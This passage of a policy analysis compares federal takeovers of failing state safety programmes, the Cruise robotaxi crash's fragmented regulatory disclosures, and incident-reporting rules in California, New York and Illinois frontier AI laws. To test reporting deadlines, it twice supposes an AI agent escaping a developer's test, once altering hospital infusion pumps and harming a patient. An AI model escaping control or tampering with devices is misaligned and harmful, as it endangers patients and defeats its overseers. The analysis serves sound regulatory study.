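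The NRC noticed the problems early, partly because it measured staffing directly, but it took months to force a decision. In July 1990 it warned Idaho that it could not have rated the programme adequate in a formal review. In February 1991 it demanded a plan within 48 hours, then allowed two more weeks. On 1 March Idaho said it would hand the programme back. Miller (1991), in *Idaho Radiation Control Program*, records that the NRC responded that day by offering technical help and priority on training courses if the state could find the money to fix the programme.

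Governor Cecil Andrus's argument was financial. Idaho received no federal money for the programme and charged its licence holders nothing. To meet NRC requirements through fees, it would have had to charge an average of about $1,175 per licence or inspection, while the NRC charged about $531. The NRC warned him that its own fees would soon rise. He gave up the programme anyway, but wrote that the state might consider taking it back if NRC fees rose. Idaho evidently has not done so, since NRC's *Idaho* still lists it as a non-Agreement State.

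The transfer took only 32 days from the governor's letter of 25 March. The Commission ordered that every Idaho licence would remain in force as if the NRC had issued it, so hospitals could keep working and licence holders were still bound by their obligations. Denton estimated that the NRC would need one or two more full-time staff, and somewhat more effort at first to clear the backlog. Legal authority passed to the NRC without a gap, but inspections had been falling behind since at least June 1990, when an NRC visit found the backlog, so the interruption was longer than the formal dates suggest.

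### When a state programme partly fails

On 3 September 1991, a fire at the Imperial Food Products chicken plant in Hamlet, North Carolina, killed 25 workers. Investigators blamed some of the deaths on locked exit doors, and nobody had inspected the plant in its 11 years of operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Taking Over Enforcement of N. Carolina Worker Safety Laws*. North Carolina ran its own workplace safety programme and wanted to keep it.

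OSHA could return fairly quickly because it had never given the state final approval and had stayed out since 1975 only under an agreement. It ended that agreement on 24 October, 51 days after the fire (*Termination of Operational Status Agreement for North Carolina State Plan*, 1991). OSHA took over new safety complaints and referrals that reached it, tips from the governor's hotline, and all complaints from workers who said they had been punished for raising safety concerns. The state continued to run the rest. Its labour commissioner, John Brooks, wanted the extra inspectors inside the state programme, where he thought they would be cheaper and less confusing for employers. He was probably right about the confusion, but his plan would have put them under the same management that had failed to inspect the plant.

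In March 1992 OSHA expanded its takeover by accepting the complaints that the state had not yet investigated. It had given North Carolina 90 days to correct its faults, judged the response insufficient, and then allowed 45 days for the state to show why it should keep its plan. The state gave satisfactory assurances in June. OSHA's *North Carolina State Plan; Suspension of Limited Concurrent Federal Enforcement* (1995) describes the improvements, which included a new law, more funding and 104 inspectors in place by February 1995. Federal enforcement largely stopped in March 1995, and OSHA (1996) granted the plan final approval in December 1996.

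The threat to withdraw approval seems to have worked here, but only after 25 deaths, hearings in Congress and a petition from the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation. After the Hamlet fire, OSHA also re-examined the other state programmes. GAO reported in 1993 that OSHA had found 20 of 21 programmes unacceptable in some important way, and that all but seven had since corrected the faults. OSHA may have raised its standards after the fire, but so many failures suggest that its routine reviews had missed a lot.

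Hawaii had final approval, so OSHA had to change the state's legal status before federal inspectors could return. Hawaii requested the change after three years of budget and staffing trouble. OSHA published its proposal in July 2012 and resumed enforcement 64 days later, on 21 September.

OSHA and Hawaii's state agency divided the work mainly by industry. Under OSHA's *Hawaii State Plan for Occupational Safety and Health* (2012), Hawaii kept construction, transport, warehousing and public employers, while OSHA took agriculture and most other industries. If an employer met a federal standard but might be breaking a stricter Hawaiian one, OSHA would refer the matter to the state. OSHA's *Operational Status Agreement Under Section 18(e)* required OSHA to respond to any death or catastrophe while the agencies settled which of them had jurisdiction.

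Hawaii was to regain enforcement over its industries in stages over three years, as it met staffing and inspection targets. OSHA promised training and mentoring during real inspections, and Hawaii Department of Labor and Industrial Relations' *HIOSH & OSHA Operational Status Agreement (OSA)* explained that federal grant money the state could not match would pay for this help instead of being returned to the federal government. The process took longer than planned, and OSHA (2017) announced that Hawaii had resumed practically all private-sector enforcement in April 2017, four and a half years after the sharing began. OSHA's *Hawaii State Plan* lists no renewed final approval, so OSHA could probably step in again with less formality.

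### What made backfill possible

The table compares the four episodes.

| State | Time before federal takeover | What the federal agency took over | Time until the state had it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 145 days from the governor's notice | Private-sector enforcement | 22 months |
| Idaho | 32 days from the governor's letter | Licensing and inspection under the agreement | Never |
| North Carolina | 51 days from the fire | Complaints and referrals | About 40 months, though some work returned earlier |
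| Hawaii | 64 days from the published proposal | Agriculture and most general industry | About 55 months, in stages |

In all four cases, a federal statute already covered the same employers or materials, and the federal agency had its own rules ready to apply, so nobody had to pass a law during the emergency. In its Idaho order, the NRC explained that it had to accept the programme because federal law did not allow these materials to go unregulated.

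Advance notice helped less than one might expect. California gave the most, five months, and inspections still dropped severely. That was long enough to recruit and train some inspectors, but OSHA had made no plan and did not know whether the courts or the legislature would reverse the decision. Hawaii's agreement let either side end it with 30 days' notice, which might be enough time to move files but is hardly enough to hire anyone.

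Idaho provides the best model for handing over files. The NRC planned to send staff to Boise to collect them. Besides the licences, the files it requested included pending applications with the reviewers' notes, inspection reports, records of telephone calls, laboratory results, and the locations of buried or leftover radioactive material. It also wanted separate lists of overdue inspections and pending decisions so that it could assign staff before the files arrived. In workplace safety, section 18 requires employers in states with their own plans to report to the federal government as if no plan existed, so OSHA has some information about an employer even if the state sends nothing.

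A state that gives up oversight can keep its open cases or transfer them. Hawaii kept the cases it had already started, so employers and witnesses didn't have to change investigators partway through. A state can do this only while it still has investigators. Idaho was closing its programme, so its pending work had to go to the NRC.

Trained people were the scarcest resource. The NRC could absorb 130 licences because it needed so few people to do so, whereas OSHA had to borrow hundreds for California from its offices elsewhere. An agreement for the state to lend OSHA its inspectors for a few months would have helped greatly, and the two governments could have negotiated one years earlier. A quarter of a century later, GAO found that OSHA still did not compile lessons from past takeovers or set time frames for stepping in.

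### Does a backstop encourage states to underfund?

A governor who knows that federal inspectors will arrive has less reason to pay for state ones. Deukmejian made nearly this argument in public, and his safety chief later listed the available federal programme among the reasons for the veto. Andrus also compared his costs with the federal alternative. A state that leaves loses a federal grant worth up to half its safety programme's budget, which should discourage leaving. This deterrent was weak in California because OSHA planned to spend almost as much as the grant on its own operations there.

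These cases are better evidence that a backstop encourages states to give up programmes than that it encourages them to neglect the ones they keep. Many states ran short of inspectors after the 2008 recession for reasons that had little to do with OSHA. Nevada completed only 59% of its planned inspections after a hiring freeze and a pay cut for all state employees, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *State Plans Falling Short of Inspection Goals; GAO* (2013). Without a federal agency behind them, these states would still have had budget crises, and their workers would have had nobody else to turn to.

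California's move to close its workplace safety programme also drew opposition from both unions and the state's main contractors' association. The Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987) reported the association's view that higher insurance premiums would more than cancel the savings.

The greater danger is probably a poor programme that neither government wants to confront. The state saves money by running it badly, and the federal agency avoids a takeover it cannot afford. GAO found that such problems could continue for years, partly because the law may not let OSHA resume enforcement quickly once it has given final approval. A bill described in ISHN's *GAO gives state workplace safety agencies a failing grade* would have let OSHA, after an opportunity for a hearing, enforce alongside a failing state without first removing the state's plan. That seems better than abolishing the federal backstop,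 because shared enforcement costs less than a full takeover and is therefore a more believable threat. Outsiders can also press for action. Barab (2023), in *state osha program*, describes a union petition that drew on OSHA's own data in seeking to end South Carolina's plan.

### State AI laws have no federal backstop

By contrast, the binding duties in US AI oversight come from state law, and there is no federal law to fall back on. If a California governor cut the Office of Emergency Services staff who read critical safety incident reports, developers would still have to file reports that might go unread. The federal testing centre could not take over as OSHA did, because it has no power to demand reports, and the FTC does not enforce California's reporting duty. If Congress removed the state laws without replacing them, no binding duties would remain to enforce.

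From January 2027, New York will be the closest thing California has to a backup, since many of the same developers will probably have to file reports there under New York law. New York could not enforce California's statute, but the two states could agree to exchange copies of reports as they arrive, give each other several months' notice before closing an office, and lend staff during a handover. They would need to make this agreement while both offices are still operating.

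Neither state has a programme for testing models, so they could not gain the skill by lending each other staff. The federal centre has that skill, and Hawaii's arrangement suggests a way to share it. Federal specialists could work beside state investigators on a real incident and train them, while the state kept the legal authority to demand evidence.

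## The Cruise robotaxi crash of 2023 and its separate investigations

Hawaii and federal OSHA divided employers by industry, so most accidents had one obvious investigator, but a driverless car crash in San Francisco had several. In October 2023 a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, ran over a woman and dragged her along the street. Cruise briefed three regulators and several city departments the next day, but only the city's transport, police and fire departments clearly learned about the dragging from their briefing.

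The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether their operators may carry passengers. San Francisco's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the two agencies' jurisdiction as overlapping. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates defects and collects crash reports from companies that make or operate automated vehicles. The Justice Department can prosecute a company that gives a federal agency false records.

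### The crash and the evidence

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The car then started moving again, reached about 7 miles per hour and dragged her roughly 20 feet before stopping with her still underneath. Cruise later told NHTSA that its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and had tried to pull the car out of traffic.

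Most of what outsiders know about Cruise's conduct comes from a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise commissioned and filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But its clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't describe GM's at all. The report's timeline, which quotes many embarrassing internal messages, is probably more reliable than the firm's judgement of motives.

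From 6:28 a.m. on 3 October, Cruise staff could watch the full 45-second video, which shows the dragging. The table lists what the company did with the video and what else it told the authorities.

| Date (2023) | Recipient | What Cruise said, showed or sent | Did it reveal the dragging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | Spoken summary; video that failed or stopped before the second movement | No |
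| 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | DMV and Highway Patrol | Spoken summary; video | Disputed for the video; not in words |
| 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | Phone call | No |
| 3 October, 1:40 p.m. | NHTSA | Full video | Yes |
| 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | One-day written report | No |
| 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire departments | Full video, played several times; answers to questions | Yes |
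| 10 or 11 October (accounts differ) | NHTSA | Ten-day written report | No |
| 13 October | DMV | A longer video from other camera angles, then the full video | Yes |
| 19 October | CPUC | Written answers; full video | Only on the video |
| 3 November | NHTSA | Updated written report | Yes |
| After its investigation began | Justice Department | Internal findings, witnesses and some privileged documents | Yes |

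### How the agencies came to hold different accounts

Cruise knew about the dragging before it met any regulator. An engineer raised it in the company's incident channel at 3:45 a.m., and managers discussed it in two meetings before 8 a.m. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, the deputy general counsel called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team still decided to play the video without describing its ending and to wait for questions.

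That plan depended on the home internet connection of one engineer, Matthew Wood, who presented the video at every meeting. The video kept freezing or going blank for NHTSA. At least two Cruise employees also remembered Wood pausing it after the first impact to take questions and never restarting it. NHTSA's staff thanked Cruise and remarked that the video was worth a thousand words. A Cruise lawyer then told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and expected questions once NHTSA had the whole file.

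What the DMV saw an hour later is still in dispute. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the meeting said Wood had played the full video, though with interruptions, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not settle the question. When Cruise brought a different recording on 13 October, a DMV official reportedly objected that it was not the one the DMV had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. The full video had nine camera views, so Cruise may well have played that file on 3 October without the DMV seeing the end of it.

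The CPUC got its first account of the crash from one phone call. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong (2023) swore that Cruise's representative told her the car had stopped immediately, and that he did not offer her any video. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered it and she had declined. Internal Cruise messages from before the dispute support his account, but they only record what employees told each other. Even by his own account, he did not tell her that the video showed anything important.

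Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a fixation on press reports that wrongly said the Cruise car had caused the crash. Different employees attended different meetings, and some first learned of the car's second movement while watching the video with officials. Senior managers never brought the teams together afterwards to compare what each agency had heard. If they had, they would have learned that only the city departments had asked about the dragging.

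The written reports should have corrected the confusion, because NHTSA required a description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise left them largely to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first one. Two senior colleagues had to approve that draft, but nobody added the dragging. Before filing the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly about the pedestrian. Someone replied that there were none, meaning no news of her condition, but he took this to cover all updates and reported none.

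The CPUC required operators to send it every report that DMV regulations required, at the same time as they filed with the DMV, a form of the dual filing described earlier. But Cruise believed that the DMV's narrative crash form applied only to cars on a testing permit, and this car was on a commercial one. The form Cruise did file covered insurance and had no narrative. Under California's reporting rules as Cruise read them, it owed neither agency a written account of the crash.

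### The four outcomes

The DMV acted first and did the most damage to the company. On 24 October 2023 it suspended Cruise's permits for commercial driverless service and driverless testing, with immediate effect and no end date. Its grounds were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It imposed no fine. Under the CPUC's rules, the suspension automatically stopped Cruise's driverless passenger service. Within days Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere, then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24% of its workforce.

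The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise in December to explain why it should not be penalised for withholding the full account for 15 days and for publicly claiming that it had shared the video "proactively". Cruise offered $75,000. The judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days, and in June 2024 the commission accepted a settlement for that amount. Claims Journal (2024) reported it as the maximum penalty. It was the maximum at the daily rate the judge used, but the December ruling, which he had co-signed, also cited a section with fines of up to $100,000 per offence. Cruise also agreed to send reports of collisions in California to both the CPUC and NHTSA.

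NHTSA settled with Cruise for $1.5 million over omissions in the company's one-day and ten-day crash reports. The *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, required Cruise to meet regularly with the agency and report on its software, traffic violations and safety measures for two years, with a possible third. Cruise also reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

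The Justice Department charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. In November 2024 the company admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company received credit for conducting an internal investigation, publishing the findings and making witnesses available.

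This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion, ten months earlier, that the evidence did not establish any intention to mislead regulators. The agreement doesn't prove that the law firm was wrong, because companies sometimes admit charges to avoid a trial, but it does suggest that the agencies were right not to treat the company's own investigation as conclusive.

The three payments total $2,112,500. All were penalties for what Cruise said about the crash, not for the dragging itself. SFist (2024) reported that the woman received $8 million in a private settlement. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty and the Justice Department imposed a criminal fine over the same one-day report. NHTSA's order had expressly left other authorities free to impose their own penalties.

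### Whether the overlap helped

Overlapping oversight gave the DMV a second source of information. The DMV learned of the car's second movement "via discussion with another government agency", which its order does not name, and by 10 October it was demanding footage of the whole event. The next day, DMV staff told the CPUC that they were trying to get a longer video. A lone regulator with only the morning briefing of 3 October might have kept believing that the car had stopped and stayed still.

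The DMV could also have learned of the dragging from the press, since *Forbes* reported it on 6 October, quoting a city politician. Overlap probably mattered more afterwards, because the agencies could compare what Cruise had given each of them and see that the omission had happened repeatedly. The comparison also gave Cruise a defence. Quinn Emanuel argued that nobody trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would have sent the full video to NHTSA the same afternoon.

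The effect of having no shared record is easier to measure. NHTSA had the full video the day after the crash, the DMV got it ten days later, and the CPUC six days after that. Each agency also set its own deadlines. NHTSA wanted written reports after one and ten days, the DMV gave Cruise about a day to produce its footage, and the CPUC allowed 14 days for answers. Cruise's driverless cars kept running in San Francisco for three weeks, with software that could let a car drive off with a person underneath. Cruise's engineers had asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet, and its managers had decided against it. If NHTSA had passed the video to the DMV that afternoon, the state could have made that decision itself much sooner.

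The agencies did share conclusions later. The CPUC adopted the facts in the DMV's suspension order, including the disputed claim about which footage the DMV had seen, and treated the DMV's finding as a breach of CPUC rules too. This saved the CPUC work, but it also made the DMV's contested memory of a video call part of the CPUC's case. Passing on the recording itself would have been safer. The DMV came closer to this when it required Cruise, as one condition of reinstatement, to hand over everything the company had given NHTSA for its investigation.

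### Cause, blame and the NTSB's priority

None of these four authorities had the job of explaining the crash independently of any penalty. NHTSA came close by evaluating whether Cruise's cars had a safety defect, but it could also force a recall. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the root cause as part of Cruise's own review. State regulators rejected calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist.

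The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes and any road crashes it chooses to take on. It can recommend changes but cannot fine anyone or suspend a permit, and its investigations do not assign blame or legal liability. Federal law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages.

Under Section 1131 of Title 49 of the U.S. Code, an NTSB investigation of a road crash has priority over those of other federal bodies. Those bodies may take part in the NTSB's fact-finding but not in its decision about the cause. They keep their own powers to investigate and to get information directly from companies and witnesses, and they and the NTSB must promptly exchange what they learn. If the Attorney General finds, after consulting the NTSB's chair, that the accident may have been an intentional crime, priority passes to the FBI.

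In the Cruise case, this rule would have put the NTSB ahead of NHTSA and the Justice Department without stopping either from asking for the video. It would not have ranked the NTSB above the DMV or the CPUC, because the priority covers only federal bodies. That limit is sensible because the DMV had to decide quickly whether the cars were safe to leave on the road, and should not have had to wait for a finding on cause, which can take a year or more.

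It is less certain that Cruise would have been franker with an investigator that could not punish it. Cruise's talking points for a call with NHTSA on 13 October described the agency's evaluations as "punitive" and harmful to reputations, which supports the case for separating the search for causes from the assignment of blame. On the first day, though, Cruise's managers worried mostly about headlines, and an NTSB investigation could also have led to bad press because the NTSB publishes its findings. An investigator that could not impose penalties would still have needed the raw recording and the authority to demand it.

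For a language-model incident like those of 2026, the equivalent of the recording would be the system's logs and a saved copy of the model. A federal priority rule alone would not cover California and New York, just as section 1131 does not cover the DMV. A simpler first step would be to require the developer to preserve the same logs for every authority with jurisdiction and send each one the same written account, signed by someone who has read the logs.

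## California, New York and Illinois frontier AI laws and their deferral to federal rules

None of the three state frontier AI laws requires a developer to preserve its logs after an incident, and each state collects its own report on its own timetable. All three laws let a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's once the state has approved the federal rule. This substituted compliance would save developers some paperwork and could give voluntary federal guidance legal force. In California and Illinois, however, the state could end up enforcing a duty to report without seeing the reports.

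### Who receives reports

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers and members of the public can file reports through a secure portal, according to the California Office of Emergency Services web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York developers will report to DIGIT, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.

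| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Event that starts the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough for a reasonable belief | Developer learns enough for a reasonable belief |
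| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | The same | The same |
| Office's first yearly summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as using the same core template. They therefore share its gaps, and the hypothetical San Francisco break-in described earlier would probably fall outside all three. Illinois and California also bar their cities from regulating frontier AI. New York's law does not address this, so a city there could in principle add another authority.

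New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the programme. This makes it harder for a governor to justify closing the office to save money, as Deukmejian did with California's safety inspectors.

Every frontier developer must report, but in all three states the civil penalties for not reporting apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's legislature cut its maximum penalties by 90% before they took effect, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. $1 million is a small sum for the largest developers, and bad publicity may worry them more.

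### One incident on four clocks

Suppose a developer's models are in use in all three states. On Monday 1 March 2027 a hospital tells the company that an infusion pump has given a patient a harmful dose. At 9 a.m. an engineer traces the change in the pump's settings to an agent that escaped from one of the company's tests. At 3 p.m. she finds that the agent also altered other pumps and that they are still running. The company's lawyers and safety staff meet at 9 a.m. on Friday 5 March and formally conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

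| Duty | Clock starts | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Warn an appropriate authority of imminent danger | Monday 1 March, 3 p.m. | Tuesday 2 March, 3 p.m. |
| Report to Illinois | Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Report to New York, counting from reasonable belief | Monday 1 March, 9 a.m. | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. |
| Report to New York, counting from determination | Friday 5 March, 9 a.m. | Monday 8 March, 9 a.m. |
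| Report to California, if "discovering" means learning the facts | Monday 1 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| Report to California, if it means reaching the conclusion | Friday 5 March | Saturday 20 March |

A company controls when it makes a determination, because it schedules the meeting, but it has much less control over when an engineer learns the facts. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the text of the reporting duty, joins the determination and reasonable-belief triggers with "or", so a developer might argue that meeting either deadline is enough. That argument is weak because it would make the reasonable-belief trigger almost pointless. Illinois avoided the question by leaving out the determination trigger. California's reporting section does not define what counts as "discovering" an incident.

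California and New York make their ordinary deadlines "subject to" the 24-hour warning, so a developer that had phoned the police on Tuesday might claim that it owed no further report. Illinois's law lacks those words. In all three states, it is safer to give the warning and also file the written report, and a careful company would probably send all the written reports by Thursday 4 March. California would then receive its report at least 12 days before SB 53 required it.

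The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and the forms also include a question about whether the model was in internal use. A developer that learns more afterwards may file an amended report but does not have to. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging, but NHTSA's rules required another report after ten days. If the engineer in the example discovered on 25 March that a second hospital was affected, and the company treated this as part of the same incident, the reporting sections would not clearly require it to tell any of the state offices.

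### How a state adopts a federal standard

California's deferral clause is in section 22757.13(h) to (j) of its Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal publisher Counsel Stack. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document must contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

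A designation affects a developer only if the developer declares to the office that it intends to follow the federal document. The federal standard then replaces California's reporting rules for that developer until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designating regulation, which it must do if the federal document no longer qualifies.

If a designated federal rule set a five-day deadline, a developer that had chosen to follow it would commit a violation by reporting on day nine. The report would have been early under California's ordinary deadline, but the developer exchanged that deadline for the federal one.

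New York copied California's clause almost word for word. In both states it covers only incident reporting, so large developers would still have to send the state their regular summaries of risk from internal use. New York added one requirement, discussed below, that developers send DIGIT copies of their federal reports.

Illinois's version is broader and harder to satisfy. It lets a developer comply with "this Act" by meeting a federal standard, and the Act's requirements include a published safety framework and an annual audit as well as incident reports. But the federal standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's, and it must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to the Act. Read literally, "this Act" would also cover whistleblower protections. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* more plausibly reads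 the clause as replacing only the corresponding state requirements.

Compliance with a substantially equivalent federal law can satisfy Illinois law, but the Illinois agency must first designate the federal law, and the developer must declare that it chooses to comply that way. The law firm Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says that such compliance would satisfy Illinois law "automatically", which the text of the act does not support.

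States had a defensive reason to write these clauses. Federal law can displace conflicting state law even where Congress has not said so. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* argues that the clauses make a finding of conflict less likely, because state officials can remove the conflict themselves. That seems right for a federal reporting rule that works much like the states' own. The clauses would help much less against a federal law written to remove state duties.

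Morrison Foerster still treated designation as a future possibility when it compared the clauses in September 2026, and California's reporting page listed no designated standard in May. The Illinois agency "shall designate" at least one federal document, while designation is optional in California and New York. Thompson Coburn describes federal policy as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures. A binding federal audit requirement of the kind Illinois demands would be a large change from that policy, so the agency may have nothing it can lawfully designate when the Act takes effect.

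### Giving voluntary guidance legal force

All three clauses expressly include guidance documents and cover a document that "imposes or states" standards. The legislatures seem to have meant to cover documents that are not binding under federal law. If California designated such a document and a developer chose to follow it, the state could treat departing from it as a violation of state law.

The October 2026 incident practices from NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency are an obvious candidate for designation. They are voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). To qualify, the document has to set a standard for reporting incidents, not just give advice on preparing for and responding to them, and that standard has to be about as strict as a 15-day or 72-hour deadline. A general recommendation to share information with the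 government would probably not qualify.

A reporting process that the White House is planning could be a better fit. According to Hoefer, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers in October that they must disclose incidents immediately. It then assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. If he produces a written standard that requires immediate reports of all critical safety incidents, it could be stricter than all three state deadlines. Illinois would still have to reject it unless it also required audits.

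Even then, the guidance would bind only the developers that chose it, and they would have little reason to. A California incident report needs four pieces of information and is due in 15 days, so a company could file it and treat the federal guidance as advice. A company that chose the guidance would avoid that filing but would be liable under state law if it missed a federal deadline. Choosing the guidance would be more attractive if several states designated the same document, since one report could then replace three.

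Federal guidance can also be hard to enforce because it often tells companies what they should consider, and a court would struggle to say that a company had failed to consider it. Illinois's penalty section adds to the difficulty because it lists particular failures, such as not reporting an incident as section 15 of the Act requires. A company that ignored some other part of a designated document would violate the Act, but the violation would not clearly match anything on the list. A state that wanted enforceable duties should designate only the passages that set deadlines and required contents.

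A designation should also name a dated version of the federal guidance. Federal agencies can usually revise guidance much faster than a state can revise a regulation, and it is unclear from the three clauses whether a designation covers later versions. If it does, federal officials could change what California enforces by revising the guidance.

### Whether the state still receives the report

New York requires a developer that follows a federal standard to send DIGIT a copy of each required incident report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities. The duty covers reports "required by such federal standards", so a developer following voluntary guidance might argue that the guidance requires none. A court would probably reject this argument, because New York law makes the guidance binding on a developer that has chosen it.

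California and Illinois have no such provision. Under both laws, a federal document can qualify even if it doesn't require any report to the state. If California designated such a document, the infusion pump report would go to a federal office and might never reach state officials. California could still sue over a late federal report, but its lawyers would have to learn from someone else that the report was late. The state office's yearly summary covers only incidents the office has reviewed, so it would leave out those from developers that had switched to the federal standard.

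Besides harming statistics, having only one recipient prevents regulators from comparing what a company gave each of them. Cruise's regulators discovered its omissions partly through such comparisons.

California can avoid this without new legislation. Its office may designate a federal document but doesn't have to, so it could refuse until the federal agency agreed in writing to forward reports within a day. It might also get copies of the reports from New York. Illinois has less bargaining power because its law requires the agency to designate any federal document that meets the conditions.

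### Switching standards and open incidents

The clauses let a developer choose the federal standard in one state and the state's own rule in another. The developer can also change its choice, and none of the three laws sets a minimum period or requires notice before a withdrawal takes effect.

Suppose a designated federal document asks for reports of near misses within 48 hours, while the state laws mostly ignore them. A developer has declared that it will follow the document and has gained a reputation for accepting the stricter standard. An agent then escapes from a test and is caught before it does any harm. The developer could withdraw its declaration the same day and argue that it is now bound only by state law, which does not require a report. If the federal document was voluntary, no authority would then be entitled to one. A court might hold that the duty to report arose when the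 incident occurred, but the statutes do not settle this. California and New York could provide in the designating regulation that a developer's choice continues to govern everything it discovers before withdrawing.

Revocation by the state raises a similar question about incidents that are already open. For example, California might designate a federal rule with a ten-day deadline, then revoke the designation on 5 March, when a developer has discovered an incident on 1 March but not yet reported it to anyone. California's 15 days might run from discovery, ending on 16 March, or from revocation, ending on 20 March. New York's 72 hours, if counted from discovery on 1 March, would have ended before a revocation on 5 March, so the developer would be late as soon as the state rule applied to it again. A court is unlikely to punish the company for that, but its lawyers would have to spend the week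 on the question while its engineers were still containing the agent.

California must revoke a designation that no longer qualifies, but doing so requires withdrawing a regulation, which can take time. If a federal agency closed its reporting office, developers that had chosen its standard might have nowhere to send reports, while state law still accepted that standard in place of its own.

Illinois's text is the least clear about what happens when a federal document stops qualifying. The agency only has to post updated guidance on its website, and a developer's choice lasts until the developer withdraws it. A developer that wanted to delay could therefore argue that it was still covered, although the better reading is that a document is no longer "designated" once the agency removes it from its list.

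The NRC faced a comparable problem when it took over Idaho's nuclear materials programme, and solved it by ordering that every state licence would remain in force. A designation could handle open incidents just as simply, by keeping the federal standard in force for anything discovered before revocation and requiring the developer to send the state a copy of whatever it has already filed.

### Passing reports on and keeping them secret

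California's Attorney General or Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and reports from a developer's employees to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies". CAISSI and the FTC are both part of the federal government. Foreign bodies are not on the list, so UK AISI or the EU's AI Office would probably have to get the reports from the developer or through the US federal government. It is unclear whether "state agencies" includes those of other states. Illinois has a similar list, but it capitalises "State", which in that Act means Illinois.

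New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a phrase that plainly covers other states and might cover foreign governments. This fits Narayan's argument that New York could share reports nationwide without new legislation.

Before passing on a report, officials in California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Three of these four are mostly reasons to withhold a report. New York's list begins with the severity of the incident and the potential for continuing risk, and includes the need to coordinate with other agencies. Its office may weigh trade secrets and security but does not have to. A New York official who wants to warn another state about the infusion pumps would therefore find it easier to justify sharing the report than a California official would. California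 may also pass on reports from employees, but its list does not include their safety. Other provisions protect these employees from retaliation, but the office should remove details that identify them before sending anything.

The state attorneys general also differ in their access to reports. Illinois's Attorney General receives every report directly. New York's office must only consider sending a report to the Attorney General, and California's office may send one but is not required to. Because the attorneys general bring the lawsuits, it would be sensible for the offices in New York and California to have a standing arrangement to forward every report.

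Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from the public-records laws of all three states. California also exempts employees' reports, and Illinois adds unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers. A journalist or competitor cannot demand an exempt document, but the exemption does not by itself forbid officials to disclose it. The laws also require officials to limit access to internal-use reports.

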